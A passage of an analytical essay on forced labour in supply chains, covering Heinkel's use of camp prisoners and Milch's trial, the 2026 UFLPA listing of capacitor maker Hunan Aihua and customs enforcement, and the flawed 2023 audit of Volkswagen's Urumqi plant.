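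Output at Oranienburg is hard to interpret too. Heinkel had the highest productivity of the seven firms in 1940, but by 1942 it had fallen behind five of the others. The decline began before the prisoners came. In 1940 the ministry had switched the works from building whole bombers to making wings for the Ju 88, and in 1942 it switched the works again, to the He 177. The second change came as the plant was taking in large numbers of prisoners, who also needed training. Budraß and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the changes of product, and the timing supports this.

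Sabotage would have been even harder to recognise. An acceptance inspector who found a badly set rivet could reject the part, but the rivet would look much the same whether the worker was untrained, exhausted or trying to bring down the aircraft. A saboteur also had good reason to make the damage look like a mistake. The ministry does not seem to have concluded that prisoners were too great a risk. Milch later testified that one of his men had told him the work at Oranienburg was good.

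Heinkel even asked its prisoners for ideas. Many arms firms collected workers' suggestions for improving production, and the Nazi labour organisation printed suggestion forms in a dozen languages. According to Budraß and colleagues, the prisoners at Oranienburg made successful technical suggestions, but their source is a self-serving letter Himmler wrote to Göring in March 1944. Some prisoners probably did make suggestions, perhaps in the hope of food or better treatment, but Himmler's letter is poor evidence of how willingly they did so.

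### The officials who asked for more workers

The armament inspectorates dealt with labour directly. In testimony published by Harvard Law School, Milch said that firms sent their requests for workers to Fritz Sauckel, the official in charge of labour recruitment, and the inspectorates reported to Speer's ministry on whether he had filled them. Industry also sent the air force monthly statistics and reports. The system was meant to fill vacancies, so an inspectorate that reported 500 unfilled places was in effect helping to request 500 more people. By then, many of the people available were not free to refuse.

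SS supervisors saw the abuse most closely, and the SS was responsible for much of it. A prisoner who complained to Kammler's building inspectors, or to the SS staff who kept up the pace of work, would have been complaining to the organisation that held him.

### What Milch knew

Milch outranked nearly all of these inspectors. He ran aircraft procurement, sat on the Central Planning Board, which divided raw materials among the arms industries, and headed the Fighter Staff jointly with Speer. An American tribunal tried him at Nuremberg from January to April 1947.

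He admitted knowing that Heinkel used camp prisoners at Oranienburg but said he had never seen them at work. He had visited the Dachau camp in 1935 and claimed to have believed ever since that the prisoners were "in the main only German criminals". He said his offices had nothing to do with requesting prisoners and that he had not known how firms got them. He also said he had opposed the underground factories as a waste of labour and materials.

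Milch's conduct makes this hard to believe. In January 1944 Messerschmitt's director had told him of the plan to use camp prisoners at St. Georgen, and Milch had approved the project. He also received regular reports from industry, and the auditors' tables for Oranienburg already showed thousands of prisoners. Nothing proves that he read those tables, but he did not need them to know that the firm was using prisoners.

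Milch disputed the accuracy of the minutes that the prosecution used against him. The minutes of a Fighter Staff meeting on 27 June 1944 list him as a speaker, although he swore he was not there. He said a single stenographer took the notes and often confused the speakers. If he was right, an isolated remark in such minutes is weak evidence. The minutes of January 1944 are more reliable on the main point, because both sides carried out the bargain recorded in them.

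According to the indictment published by Mazal Library, the Central Planning Board determined how many workers the war economy needed and requisitioned them. The defence replied that the board had discussed labour only to get the information it needed to distribute raw materials. But a board that sets production targets also roughly determines how many workers the factories will need. The judges found that the board had dealt with labour as a matter in its own right.

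The judges convicted Milch of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The UN War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports Vol 7* lists slave labour, the deportation of civilians, the cruel treatment of foreign workers and the forced use of prisoners of war in war operations. This summary does not mention camp prisoners separately, so it does not show a specific finding about Oranienburg. The judges cleared him over medical experiments that people under his command had carried out, because he was too remote from those responsible. Forced labour was much closer to his daily work, since planning aircraft production required planning for workers.

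The tribunal sentenced Milch to life imprisonment. John J. McCloy, the American High Commissioner in Germany, later reduced the sentence to 15 years, according to WordDisk's *Milch Trial*.

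## Hunan Aihua's capacitors: the US import ban on goods linked to Xinjiang

On 31 July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that it was adding 43 Chinese companies to the Entity List, its register under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) of 2021. Customs officers must treat listed companies' goods as products of forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. One of the 43 was Hunan Aihua Group, among China's largest makers of capacitors. DHS's *Notice Regarding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026) made the additions official on 3 August. These were the first additions since January 2025 and took the list from 144 companies to 187. DHS added three genetics firms in October, bringing the total to 190, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026).

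DHS listed Aihua because it believes the company buys chemical foil and other materials from Xinjiang, according to the Reuters report in ChinaTechNews' *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026). The allegation concerns Aihua's purchases, not how it treats workers in its own factories. The law firm Kelley Drye (2026) sorts the 43 companies by legal ground. Four are listed for working with the Xinjiang government to recruit, move or receive workers. Forty-one, including Aihua, are listed for buying from the region or through government labour schemes. Two companies are in both groups.

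Aihua makes aluminium electrolytic capacitors, as Alvarez & Marsal's *DHS Adds 43 Entities to the UFLPA Entity List* (2026) notes. Each is mainly two strips of aluminium foil rolled up in a small can with a conducting liquid between them. The manufacturer etches the foil to enlarge its surface, then uses an electric current to grow a very thin layer of insulating oxide on it. "Chemical foil" is probably a translation of the Chinese term for foil treated this way. If so, DHS's claim concerns the most important material in the product.

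Xinjiang produces such materials. A notice from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) describes Xinjiang Zhonghe, a company already on the list, as a maker of high-purity aluminium, electronic foil and electrode foil. Reuters did not name Aihua's supplier, which may or may not be Xinjiang Zhonghe.

Reuters lists Aihua's markets as consumer electronics, industrial equipment, cars and renewable energy, and does not mention AI servers. Server power supplies commonly use capacitors of this type, so some could well contain Aihua's, but finding out would require checking each model.

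### How labour transfers can be forced labour

Chinese officials describe labour transfer programmes, which place Uyghurs and other minorities in jobs, as poverty relief. The UFLPA specifically covers the "poverty alleviation" programme and "pairing assistance", under which richer parts of China support development in Xinjiang.

The transfers are separate from the internment camps, although the same authorities are responsible for both. In a letter from Democratic members of Congress, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) write that up to two million people have been detained in the camps since 2017. They quote a State Department description of the methods the authorities use to make detainees work, including "threats of physical violence, forcible drug intake, physical and sexual abuse, and torture". This description applies to detainees, and does not establish that every transferred worker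 has suffered the same abuse.

An official may instead offer a transferred worker a job and expect them to accept. The authorities have interned so many people in the region that refusing could seem very dangerous even if the official makes no threat. Consent given out of fear isn't free, which is the main reason to regard the transfers as forced labour even when the workers are paid and live outside a camp.

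Global Rights Compliance found evidence of labour transfers in the titanium, lithium and other mineral industries. Human Rights Watch reported in February 2024 that aluminium producers in Xinjiang, and the coal mines and power plants that supply them, had also taken part in transfers, according to AlCircle's *US adds five Xinjiang aluminium producers to forced labour entity list*.

China denies all of this. Its embassy in Washington called the allegation of forced labour "nothing but a lie" and said that Chinese law prohibits forced labour and that workers in Xinjiang choose their jobs freely and are paid. *China Slams US Move to Expand Xinjiang Forced-Labor Entity List* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry and the China Cotton Association also objected to the July listings.

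The existence of a law doesn't show that officials obey it, and people can receive wages for work they were not free to refuse. The claim about free choice matters most, and investigators could test it by interviewing workers in private. But a letter from members of Congress of both parties calls independent and trustworthy monitoring of labour conditions in China impossible (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026). *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise argues that audits and inspections don't work well against state-imposed forced labour. So outsiders often cannot establish whether a particular worker in a particular factory agreed to be there, and US law resolves this uncertainty against the importer.

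Xinjiang's authorities combine coercion and business somewhat as the SS did when it ran both the camps and DEST, the company that made aircraft parts in them. CSIS describes the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps as a paramilitary conglomerate that governs parts of the region, controls companies, and runs internment camps, prisons and labour transfers. A buyer couldn't rely on such an organisation to say whether its workers were free, because it might be coercing them.

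### From Section 307 to the presumption

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, under Section 307 of the Tariff Act. CSIS writes that the government did not really enforce the ban until Congress removed legal barriers in 2015. Customs can issue a withhold release order if it reasonably suspects that particular goods involve forced labour. Importers then have three months to export the goods, destroy them or argue for their release. If the evidence is strong enough to establish probable cause, customs can issue a "finding" and seize the goods. In *New Compliance Tools*, McAllister, Akers and colleagues (2026) count four withhold release orders in the first half of 2026, compared with five in 2025 and two in 2024.

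These orders require the government to gather evidence about specific goods or producers, which is hard to do in Xinjiang. The UFLPA, which Congress passed almost unanimously, therefore reversed the burden of proof from June 2022. The law presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on its Entity List, involved forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Under the EU's coming ban, the authorities will have to prove that forced labour was used.

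The ban covers products that contain any amount of prohibited material, including products from third countries, according to Air Freight News' *Aluminum is one of three products added to the UFLPA Strategy* (2024).

The Entity List extends the presumption beyond Xinjiang. Of the 43 companies that DHS added in July, 19 are outside the region, including Aihua. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region welcomes this in *43 Companies Added to UFLPA Entity List* (2026), because it believes forced labour from the region affects supply chains all over China. But Kelley Drye points out that customs may now detain these companies' goods even if nothing in them came from Xinjiang. The presumption would apply even to an Aihua capacitor made entirely from Japanese foil.

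A listing is also weaker evidence than it may sound. In the CBP notice that describes Xinjiang Zhonghe, the government's stated standard for another company is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific information, that it buys from the region, which is well short of proof. DHS's public explanation for listing the three genetics firms mostly concerns their role in monitoring minorities with genetic data, but its legal ground for all three concerns the movement of workers. A listed company can ask the government to remove it, but the presumption applies in the meantime. When one company sued, the US Court of International Trade appeared to uphold the listing process, according to CSIS.

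### Two ways to get goods released

In June 2026 CBP published guidance that distinguishes between a "direct input" and a "potential input". If CBP has determined that a product contains something from Xinjiang or a listed company, it refuses entry, and the importer can export the goods, destroy them or file a protest within 180 days. If CBP only suspects a connection, it can detain the goods while the importer responds.

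The importer normally has 30 days to do so, and Customs may grant up to two extensions, for a maximum of 90 days in total. If the importer doesn't respond in that time, the goods count as excluded. The importer can make one of two arguments.

The importer can ask for an *applicability review* and try to show that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company. Commercial records can show where the goods came from. Alternatively, it can ask for an *exception review*, in which it accepts that there is a connection but tries to prove, with "clear and convincing evidence", that nobody used forced labour. This requires evidence about working conditions, and there is hardly any trustworthy way to get that in Xinjiang. The government must also report every exception to Congress within 30 days, which Alvarez & Marsal believe has helped to keep exceptions rare.

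To get an exception for goods containing an Aihua capacitor, an importer would have to show that everyone who worked on the capacitor and its materials did so freely. Few importers could do this, so the realistic options are to prove that the capacitor isn't in the goods or to replace it.

Even for an applicability review, CBP requires ordinary business records that trace the goods back to the raw materials and identify every company at every step, with English translations. Sworn statements and redacted documents are not enough. If a single supplier's records are missing, the whole submission can fail. The importer pays for storage throughout and may need a bond worth three times the value of the goods.

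Customs expects importers to do much of this work before shipping. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a case study in the new guidance in which an importer screens its supply chain for risks in advance.

### What customs has stopped

McAllister and colleagues report that customs stopped 17,651 shipments under the UFLPA between October 2024 and April 2026 and refused entry to 10,959 of them, or 62%. Electronics made up $179.67 million, or about 60%, of the value of the stopped shipments. The exact share is uncertain because the published figures for each industry add up to about $300 million, but the published total is $294.76 million. Across all industries, the average stopped shipment was worth less than $17,000, far less than a rack of AI servers.

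The label "electronics" is also misleading. In 2023 the customs category covered all of one chapter of the tariff code and part of another, and most of the shipments in it were solar products, according to International Trade Today's *Solar Dominates Shipments Stopped Under UFLPA, Though Excluded at Much Lower Rate* (2023). By March 2023, customs had stopped 1,627 electronics shipments, half of all the shipments it had stopped under the law.

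In early 2026, Reuters reported that "semiconductor devices", the tariff code that includes solar panels, made up $3.26 billion of the $3.94 billion in goods that customs had stopped since 2022 (Groom, 2026). Customs later released more than 79% of that by value. This is the best available figure for the share of electronics released, but it mostly describes solar panels, so it is a poor guide to how customs would treat a server or a capacitor.

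The release rate is much lower when measured by number of shipments. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), another law firm, reports that customs stopped about 7,325 shipments across all industries in fiscal year 2025 and released only about 6.5% of them. Large, expensive consignments of solar panels probably explain most of the difference, since customs let many of them in after a review.

Even official totals are described inconsistently. HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026), which reproduces the government's announcement, says 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion were "denied entry". Reuters gives the same numbers for shipments "stopped". The government's wording must be more accurate, because customs has stopped goods worth about $4 billion.

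The value of stopped goods fell by almost 90%, from $1.78 billion in 2024 to $187.7 million in 2025. The trend in the number of stopped shipments is less clear. DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi complain that stops fell from an average of 1,062 a month between November 2024 and March 2025 to 224 a month between April and August. But the earlier period was exceptionally busy. Compared with the 2024 average of 383 a month, the fall was still substantial, at about 40%.

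CSIS was particularly worried that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had stopped only 14 shipments in July 2025. DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi cite a report that CBP changed the number to 184 after a reporter asked about it. They asked the government to explain the change.

CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the agency now counts each import transaction as a shipment, so the new numbers can't be compared directly with the old ones. Under the new method, Kelley Drye describes detentions as fairly steady at about 900 a month, but its total of just over 13,000 since January 2025 works out at only 700 to 800 a month, depending on when the data end. McAllister and colleagues find that enforcement in fiscal year 2026 is roughly in line with 2025. Most likely, then, stops fell sharply in the spring of 2025 and have not returned to their earlier peak.

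The reason for the decline is less clear. DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi suspect that customs moved resources to President Trump's new tariffs. Kelley Drye attributes the fall in value to a shift away from expensive solar shipments. Importers may also have cleaned up their supply chains, in which case fewer stops would be good news. The statistics don't show whether officers found fewer suspect goods or checked fewer shipments.

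The government has since shown renewed interest. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) notes that the July listings came a week after the government's forced-labour tariffs took effect. However, hundreds more proposed listings are awaiting approval, according to the bipartisan letter of September 2026. Until DHS acts on them, an importer who checks suppliers only against the list will miss those companies.

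### Eight cents of capacitors in a server

Suppose an American cloud company imports a $250,000 server from Mexico. Its power supply, from Thailand, contains two Aihua capacitors that cost four cents each. The import ban has no minimum amount, so eight cents' worth of parts is enough to bar the whole server.

The papers that could reveal the capacitors are spread across at least six companies.

| Company | Records it holds | What someone could learn from them |
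|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, US | Purchase order, invoice, customs declaration | The server came from Mexico |
| Server assembler, Mexico | Parts list for the server | Who made the power supply, and which model it is |
| Power-supply maker, Thailand | Parts list, purchase orders, production records | Which capacitor brands it allows and perhaps which it used |
| Parts distributor | Invoices, delivery notes | Which capacitors it bought from Aihua and who received them |
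| Aihua, Hunan | Foil purchases, production records | Who supplied the foil |
| Foil maker and aluminium smelter | Metal purchases, furnace records | Whether the metal came from Xinjiang |

Tracing is most likely to fail in Thailand. The cloud company has no contract with the power-supply maker, which may regard its parts list as a trade secret. Redacting the list wouldn't help, because CBP doesn't accept redacted documents. Even the full list might not show which capacitors are in a particular server. Capacitors with the same ratings are largely interchangeable, so a manufacturer often approves several brands and uses whichever is in stock. To find out, someone has to match the power supply's serial number to the batch of capacitors the factory was using that day. If the factory didn't record the batch, the information may no longer exist.

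A search can also miss a company that uses more than one name. Aihua also trades as AiSHi, so a search for its full legal name could miss a purchase order that gives only the brand. DHS's July update included new names for two companies already on the list, so anyone checking an old copy would miss those names. Historians have a similar problem with the tunnels at St. Georgen, which appear under several code names.

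A customs officer in Texas would have no obvious reason to suspect a server from Mexico. An engineer could open the power supply and perhaps read the brand on the capacitors, but customs can't do that with every server. Suspicion would more likely come from trade data. Kelley Drye describes how customs traces goods to listed companies through supply chains and corporate connections, and customs has detained many shipments from Mexico, Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam. A record of Aihua selling to the Thai factory might be enough for customs to treat the capacitors as a potential input and detain the server.

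The cloud company would then have 30 days to get records from companies in several countries, some of which it may never have heard of. Even if the Thai factory can prove that it used a different brand in this batch, the cloud company may still need to trace those capacitors back to the raw aluminium, because foil from Xinjiang would bring them under the ban too. The check is easier when a supplier is on the Entity List, because the presumption then applies automatically, but with an unlisted supplier the importer has to trace the aluminium to its source.

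If the capacitors turn out to be Aihua's, the sensible solution is to replace the power supply. A German carmaker made a similar fix after DHS listed a Chinese parts maker in December 2023. The carmaker told customs that it had found the company's parts in cars on their way to the United States, and customs let it keep the cars in port while it replaced the parts. CSIS notes that researchers had already linked the supplier to the carmaker in 2022, but the carmaker reported the parts only after the listing. This is good evidence that legal risk can make a company act when published research has not. Congress also reported that other carmakers with the same supplier had apparently not come forward.

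None of the records in the table describes how anyone was treated. The state auditors at Heinkel's Oranienburg works could at least read how many prisoners worked there. Someone with every document in this example would know which companies handled the aluminium, but would need other evidence about their workers.

### Aluminium, gold and silicon from Xinjiang

Xinjiang's aluminium could reach servers through heat sinks and cold plates as well as capacitors. The region produces about 9% of the world's aluminium, according to AlCircle, which cites Human Rights Watch. Crowell & Moring's *Aluminum from Xinjiang Could Be at Risk of Being Tainted* (2022) reports that the consultancy Horizon Advisory found signs associated with forced labour that year at all eight of Xinjiang's major aluminium companies. Horizon also named information technology and electronics among the industries at risk. This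 evidence doesn't show which electronics contain the companies' metal.

Coercion may also occur earlier in the supply chain than the smelter. Smelting aluminium takes a great deal of electricity, and Human Rights Watch found labour transfers at the coal mines and power plants too. A smelter could therefore employ no transferred workers and still depend on them for its power. DHS has begun to look at smelters' suppliers. In July it listed Tianshan Aluminum and seven subsidiaries, including producers of the carbon blocks that smelters use up as they make the metal. The reasons it gave for the July listings include purchases of these blocks and of petroleum coke, which is used to make them.

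DHS also listed Shandong Gold Mining, one of the world's largest gold producers, along with its smelting company and the subsidiary that runs the largest gold mine in Xinjiang. Refiners mix gold from many sources, so a buyer of chips or circuit boards would find it very hard to show that none of the gold in them came from a listed company.

Most of the evidence on silicon, the raw material of chips, is about solar panels. CSIS cites estimates by Bernreuter Research that Xinjiang's share of the world's solar-grade polysilicon capacity fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8% by mid-2025. But over the same period its share of China's metallurgical-grade silicon, the cruder material that polysilicon producers purify, rose to 53%. Chipmakers need much purer polysilicon than solar companies do, so these figures don't show that AI processors contain silicon from Xinjiang. Bernreuter thinks it very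 likely that the three major polysilicon producers outside China no longer buy any raw materials there. A chipmaker that gets its silicon from them should face less risk.

The American ban has changed what companies sell to the United States. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of company representatives said they were checking their suppliers against the Entity List. In March 2025 Ma Xingrui, then the Communist Party's leader in Xinjiang, called the sanctions "one of the biggest challenges in the region's development". He had political reasons to blame foreigners for economic problems, but the admission is still notable.

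There is much less evidence that the ban has helped the workers. CSIS reasonably argues that continuing forced labour does not make the law a failure, any more than continuing murders make laws against murder a failure. But suppliers can still sell the goods that American importers reject to other buyers. The largest Chinese solar companies now run separate production lines for the United States, using polysilicon from outside China. The Chinese state can also make up for some of the losses. A study that CSIS cites found that American sanctions reduced the market value of companies controlled by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps by about $129 million, and that these companies then benefited from cheaper loans, lower taxes and larger subsidies.

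Tomato paste is the clearest example of this split between markets. The BBC tested paste with a chemical method that can identify where the tomatoes grew. In Britain and the EU, it found paste labelled as Italian that contained Chinese tomatoes, which supply records linked to Xinjiang. It found no Chinese tomatoes in the Italian paste it tested from American shops.

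## Volkswagen in Urumqi: a factory audit under state coercion

On 5 December 2023 Volkswagen announced that an audit of its joint-venture car plant in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, had found no sign of forced labour. American law presumes forced labour in Xinjiang partly because outsiders can rarely find out how people there came to their jobs, but Volkswagen's auditors entered the plant, read the payroll and interviewed 40 people. The case therefore tests whether an audit can establish if workers are forced when the state is the source of coercion.

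The Urumqi plant opened in 2013 and belonged to Volkswagen's joint venture with SAIC Motor, a Chinese state-owned carmaker. It built cars until 2019 and then served mainly as a distribution centre, according to CNN (2024). Volkswagen used camp prisoners as forced labour during the Second World War.

Investors had been pressing Volkswagen about Xinjiang. MSCI, which rates companies for investors, gave it a "red flag" over the allegations in November 2022, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Volkswagen says audit finds no sign of forced labour at Xinjiang site*. In June 2023 the chief executive, Oliver Blume, promised investors an independent audit that would give the public "full transparency", according to Dachverband Kritische Aktionärinnen und Aktionäre's *Open letter to Volkswagen with questions about the announced audit*.

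### Who carried it out

Volkswagen hired Löning, a Berlin consultancy whose founder, Markus Löning, had been Germany's human rights commissioner. Radio Free Asia's *Leaked audit of VW’s Xinjiang plant contains flaws* reports that Löning commissioned Liangma Law, a firm in Shenzhen, to carry out the examination. In its public summary, in *ESG Controversies* (2024), Volkswagen did not name the law firm but credited it with "extensive experience in social audits". Volkswagen reported above-average pay, almost no overtime and no violations of three ILO conventions. Six days after the announcement, MSCI replaced the red flag with an orange one.

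Löning's staff had already begun to object. ThePrint reports that the consultancy posted a statement saying that no team member apart from its founder, one adviser and two Chinese lawyers had "participated in, supported or backed this project". Markus Löning stood by the audit, but told the Financial Times that it rested mainly on documents, because even workers who knew of something "cannot say that in an interview". Three campaign groups asked Volkswagen why, in that case, the auditors had interviewed anybody. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO questions to Volkswagen following publication of audit results* (2024) shows that the company referred them to its published summary and declined to discuss details. Volkswagen did not publish the full report.

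In August 2024 an anonymous sender in Germany mailed a copy of the audit report to Campaign for Uyghurs, an advocacy group in Washington, which passed it to the researcher Adrian Zenz. Most of what outsiders know about the audit comes from his paper *An Assessment of the Audit of Volkswagen’s Controversial Factory in Xinjiang* (Zenz, 2024). Zenz is a prominent critic of China's policies in Xinjiang and hardly neutral, but he sent questions to everyone he named, and nobody disputed that the document was genuine. Judy Gearhart, who helped develop the standard the auditors claimed to use, reviewed his analysis.

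### The steps of an audit

The client and the auditor first agree on which sites and workers the audit will cover and which standard it will apply. In Urumqi the audit covered only the plant's own employees. It excluded suppliers and the venture's test track at Turpan, although Zenz cites reports by the construction company that the track project had employed transferred Uyghur workers in 2017 and 2018. The most specific evidence linking the venture to labour transfers therefore concerned a site that the auditors did not have to examine. The standard was SA8000, a private code for working conditions that, according to Gearhart, was not designed to detect state-imposed forced labour.

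Volkswagen announced the audit more than four months before the visit, which ended on 3 November. According to The Outlaw Ocean's *Can Social Audits Work in China?*, US customs advised companies that same month that it would treat an audit as credible evidence only if the visit was unannounced, covered every indicator of forced labour and included interviews in workers' native languages. The Urumqi audit failed the first two conditions. On the third, the auditors offered a Uyghur translator, but Zenz could not tell who had appointed the translator.

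Auditors then review documents. Markus Löning said the team had checked the contracts and three years of salary payments of all 197 employees. Such a check won't show whether an official pressured someone to take the job. Heinkel's records listed camp prisoners separately, but a Uyghur whom the state has placed in a factory may have the same contract and pay as their coworkers. The check also seems to have missed people who had left. Volkswagen said the plant had 238 workers in February 2023, and the auditors found 197 in November, so at least 41 had left in between.

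The auditors had expected the factory to follow SA8000. When they learned that it used other rules, they had no time to ask for different documents, but still wrote that SA8000's principles "were realised and observed".

The auditors chose eight managers and 32 other employees to interview. Nine of the 40 (22.5%) belonged to ethnic minorities, who made up 24% of the workforce, so the sample was reasonably representative. The interviews were much worse. The auditors first briefed the interviewees as a group in an open part of the factory, so colleagues could see who was taking part. They then streamed the sessions live to Liangma's office in Shenzhen. They asked the managers open questions, including whether they had seen coercion, but asked the other employees only closed questions, none of them directly about forced labour. Nobody examined whether the state had sent workers to the plant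 or whether they could safely quit.

After a visit, auditors usually grade the factory and give it a plan for correcting any problems, but grades alone do little to improve compliance. In *Cooperation and Punishment*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) studied a buyer that first tried cooperation and later threatened to drop suppliers that failed. Under cooperation, a failing grade had almost no effect on a factory's later compliance. Once the buyer added the threat, a failing grade improved compliance by 0.8 standard deviations and cut the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points.

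The auditors in Urumqi reported no violations, so there was nothing to correct. Even if they had found transferred workers, threatening to withdraw business would have put pressure on a factory manager, who cannot cancel a government programme. Volkswagen can put pressure on Chinese suppliers in more ordinary disputes. For example, *VW, Mercedes-Benz Launch Probes Into Xingyu* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Volkswagen opened an investigation into a car-lamp maker that had cancelled the contracts of 107 new graduates.

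The Outlaw Ocean notes that factories often pay for their own audits, which makes a favourable report more likely. Volkswagen commissioned the Urumqi audit; it part-owned the plant and badly wanted good news for its investors. The lawyers who wrote the report protected themselves with a disclaimer that nobody should rely on it for "any purpose".

When the leak became public, Volkswagen told Radio Free Asia that it always followed the law in its communications and had never deceived investors or the public. It did not answer Zenz's criticisms of the method.

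The audit's conclusion could still be correct. Zenz's analysis does not show that any of the 197 employees was coerced. Volkswagen says some had worked there for up to ten years, so they joined before the mass internments began in 2017. Good pay and light work are also not typical of forced labour. But Volkswagen presented the audit as evidence that workers were free, and the auditors had not collected what they needed to show that.

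### What forty interviews can reveal

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether workers can speak. Suppose a share *p* of a factory's workers is coerced, and each coerced worker would tell an interviewer with probability *d*. A randomly chosen interview then produces a disclosure with probability *pd*, and produces none with probability 1 − *pd*. If the interviews are independent, the chance that all *n* of them produce nothing is (1 − *pd*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

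1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*.

The table assumes that 30% of the workers are coerced. The figures are illustrative and not estimates for Urumqi.

| Chance that a coerced worker tells (*d*) | 9 interviews | 40 interviews | 197 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one coerced worker in ten would talk, 40 interviews are a fairly good test. If only one in a hundred would, the auditors will probably hear nothing even if they interview every employee in a plant the size of Urumqi's. If none can speak, more interviews do not help.

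The column for nine interviews matters because labour transfers target minorities, and only nine of the people interviewed in Urumqi belonged to a minority. The other 31 interviews added little evidence about such transfers, though those interviewees may have been witnesses.

How much a clean result should reassure an investor depends on *d*. An investor might initially think it equally likely that 30% of a factory's workers are coerced and that none are. After 40 interviews without a disclosure, the investor should lower the probability of coercion from 50% to about 23% if *d* is 10%, but only to 47% if *d* is 1%. If *d* is zero, the probability should stay at 50%.

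The formula also overstates the chance of a disclosure, because workers in one factory tend to fear the same things. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone is too frightened to speak, and otherwise each coerced worker talks with probability 20%. The average probability that a coerced worker talks is still 10%, but the chance of at least one disclosure in 40 interviews falls from 70% to 46%, and no number of interviews can raise it above 50%.

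Auditors can raise *d* by meeting workers away from the factory, keeping names secret and asking open questions. In Urumqi they did the opposite in all three respects, at least with ordinary staff, and Markus Löning's own remark implies that *d* was close to zero. Zenz acknowledges that the auditors may have avoided sensitive questions to protect the workers. That would have been a decent reason, since an honest answer might have led to a worker's detention, but it is also a reason not to present the interviews as evidence.

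Fear can silence workers even without a state programme behind it. Nearly 100 migrant workers at one garment factory in Mauritius would not say what they had paid recruiters because they feared retaliation, according to the investigative group Transparentem in *2nd Transparentem rejoinder re migrant worker abuse in Mauritius garment factories* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre). They did disclose smaller payments for travel and food. An interviewer who asks openly can at least notice and report such a refusal, which a questionnaire that never raises the subject would miss.

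### False records and rehearsed answers

Factories often deceive auditors even where the state has no part in the abuse. Cornell University researchers analysed 40,458 audits from 13 countries over seven years and judged about 45% unreliable, and more than half of those in China and India (*Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working*, The Conversation). The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as they would if managers had falsified timesheets and payslips. The data came from clothing supply chains, so the rate may differ in other industries.

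Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) describes how factory auditors are deceived, based on the group's investigations in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. AsiaGlobal Online reports that at almost every site the group investigated in India and Myanmar, people said managers had ordered young workers to hide during audits, in places such as dormitories, bathrooms and a factory cellar. Some employers and recruiters also coached workers to lie about their ages and changed the birth dates on their identity papers. Several of the factories denied this. In a more recent example of coaching, a Burmese worker in Thailand described pre-selected colleagues giving auditors rehearsed answers, according to *Auditing industry fails to protect migrant workers* (Duncan, 2025).

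Auditors have also missed workers supplied by a state. In December 2020, US customs stopped two shipments of clothes that North Koreans had made at a factory in the Chinese border city of Dandong. The manufacturer submitted two audits as proof that it used no forced labour. The Outlaw Ocean reports that an administrative law judge rejected the audits because the auditors did not speak Korean and had probably not tried to find out whether any workers were North Korean.

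A case in Xinjiang is even closer to Volkswagen's. According to *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (Zenz and Nova, 2020), an auditor found no forced labour at a plant run by Huafu, a large yarn maker, although the company's training manager had told Chinese media that the government was sending it workers. The evidence about the Turpan test track also came from company and state media. Where workers can't speak freely, publicity from officials and managers may be the better source, at least while those officials and managers are still proud of the transfers.

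### Why auditors left Xinjiang

In September 2020 five organisations said they would no longer provide labour audits or inspections in Xinjiang: Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany, RINA of Italy, and Sumerra and WRAP of the United States. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Five audit firms to stop labour-audits in Xinjiang* reports that three of them had conducted or commissioned audits there, and links the decision to concerns about restricted access. The Better Cotton Initiative, which licenses cotton farms, also withdrew the following month, calling the region "an increasingly untenable operating environment" (Human Rights Watch, 2020).

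The US State Department reported in July 2021 that the Chinese authorities had detained or harassed auditors, that audits often relied on government translators, and that workers faced reprisals for reporting abuse. That year the authorities also forced Verité, an American labour-rights organisation, to close its China office, according to The Wire China's *Crisis of Confidence* (2022). By the time Volkswagen commissioned its audit two years later, several of the best-known firms had refused this kind of work, which may help to explain why the audit went to a law firm with no visible record of doing it.

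China has since added a legal risk. Rules issued in April 2026 prohibit collecting information about supply chains in China "in violation of relevant state provisions". *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that this could cover forced-labour audits. *Two Regulations, One Direction*, by the law firm Steptoe, argues that the rules do not ban legitimate audits but make it riskier to break existing data and security laws. Even if Steptoe is right, an auditor has to guess what the authorities will consider legitimate, and a cautious one will probably avoid asking about labour transfers.

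Western governments still encourage audits. In *Twenty-Five More Years of CSR?*, LeBaron (2026) quotes American guidance that calls them "useful tools" for identifying forced-labour risks, and argues that new laws are enlarging the market for private auditors despite the evidence of cheating. The guidance is defensible for ordinary workplaces, because audits can find locked exits or unpaid wages. In Xinjiang, however, almost any audit a company could realistically obtain would fail customs' own conditions.

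### The sale of the plant

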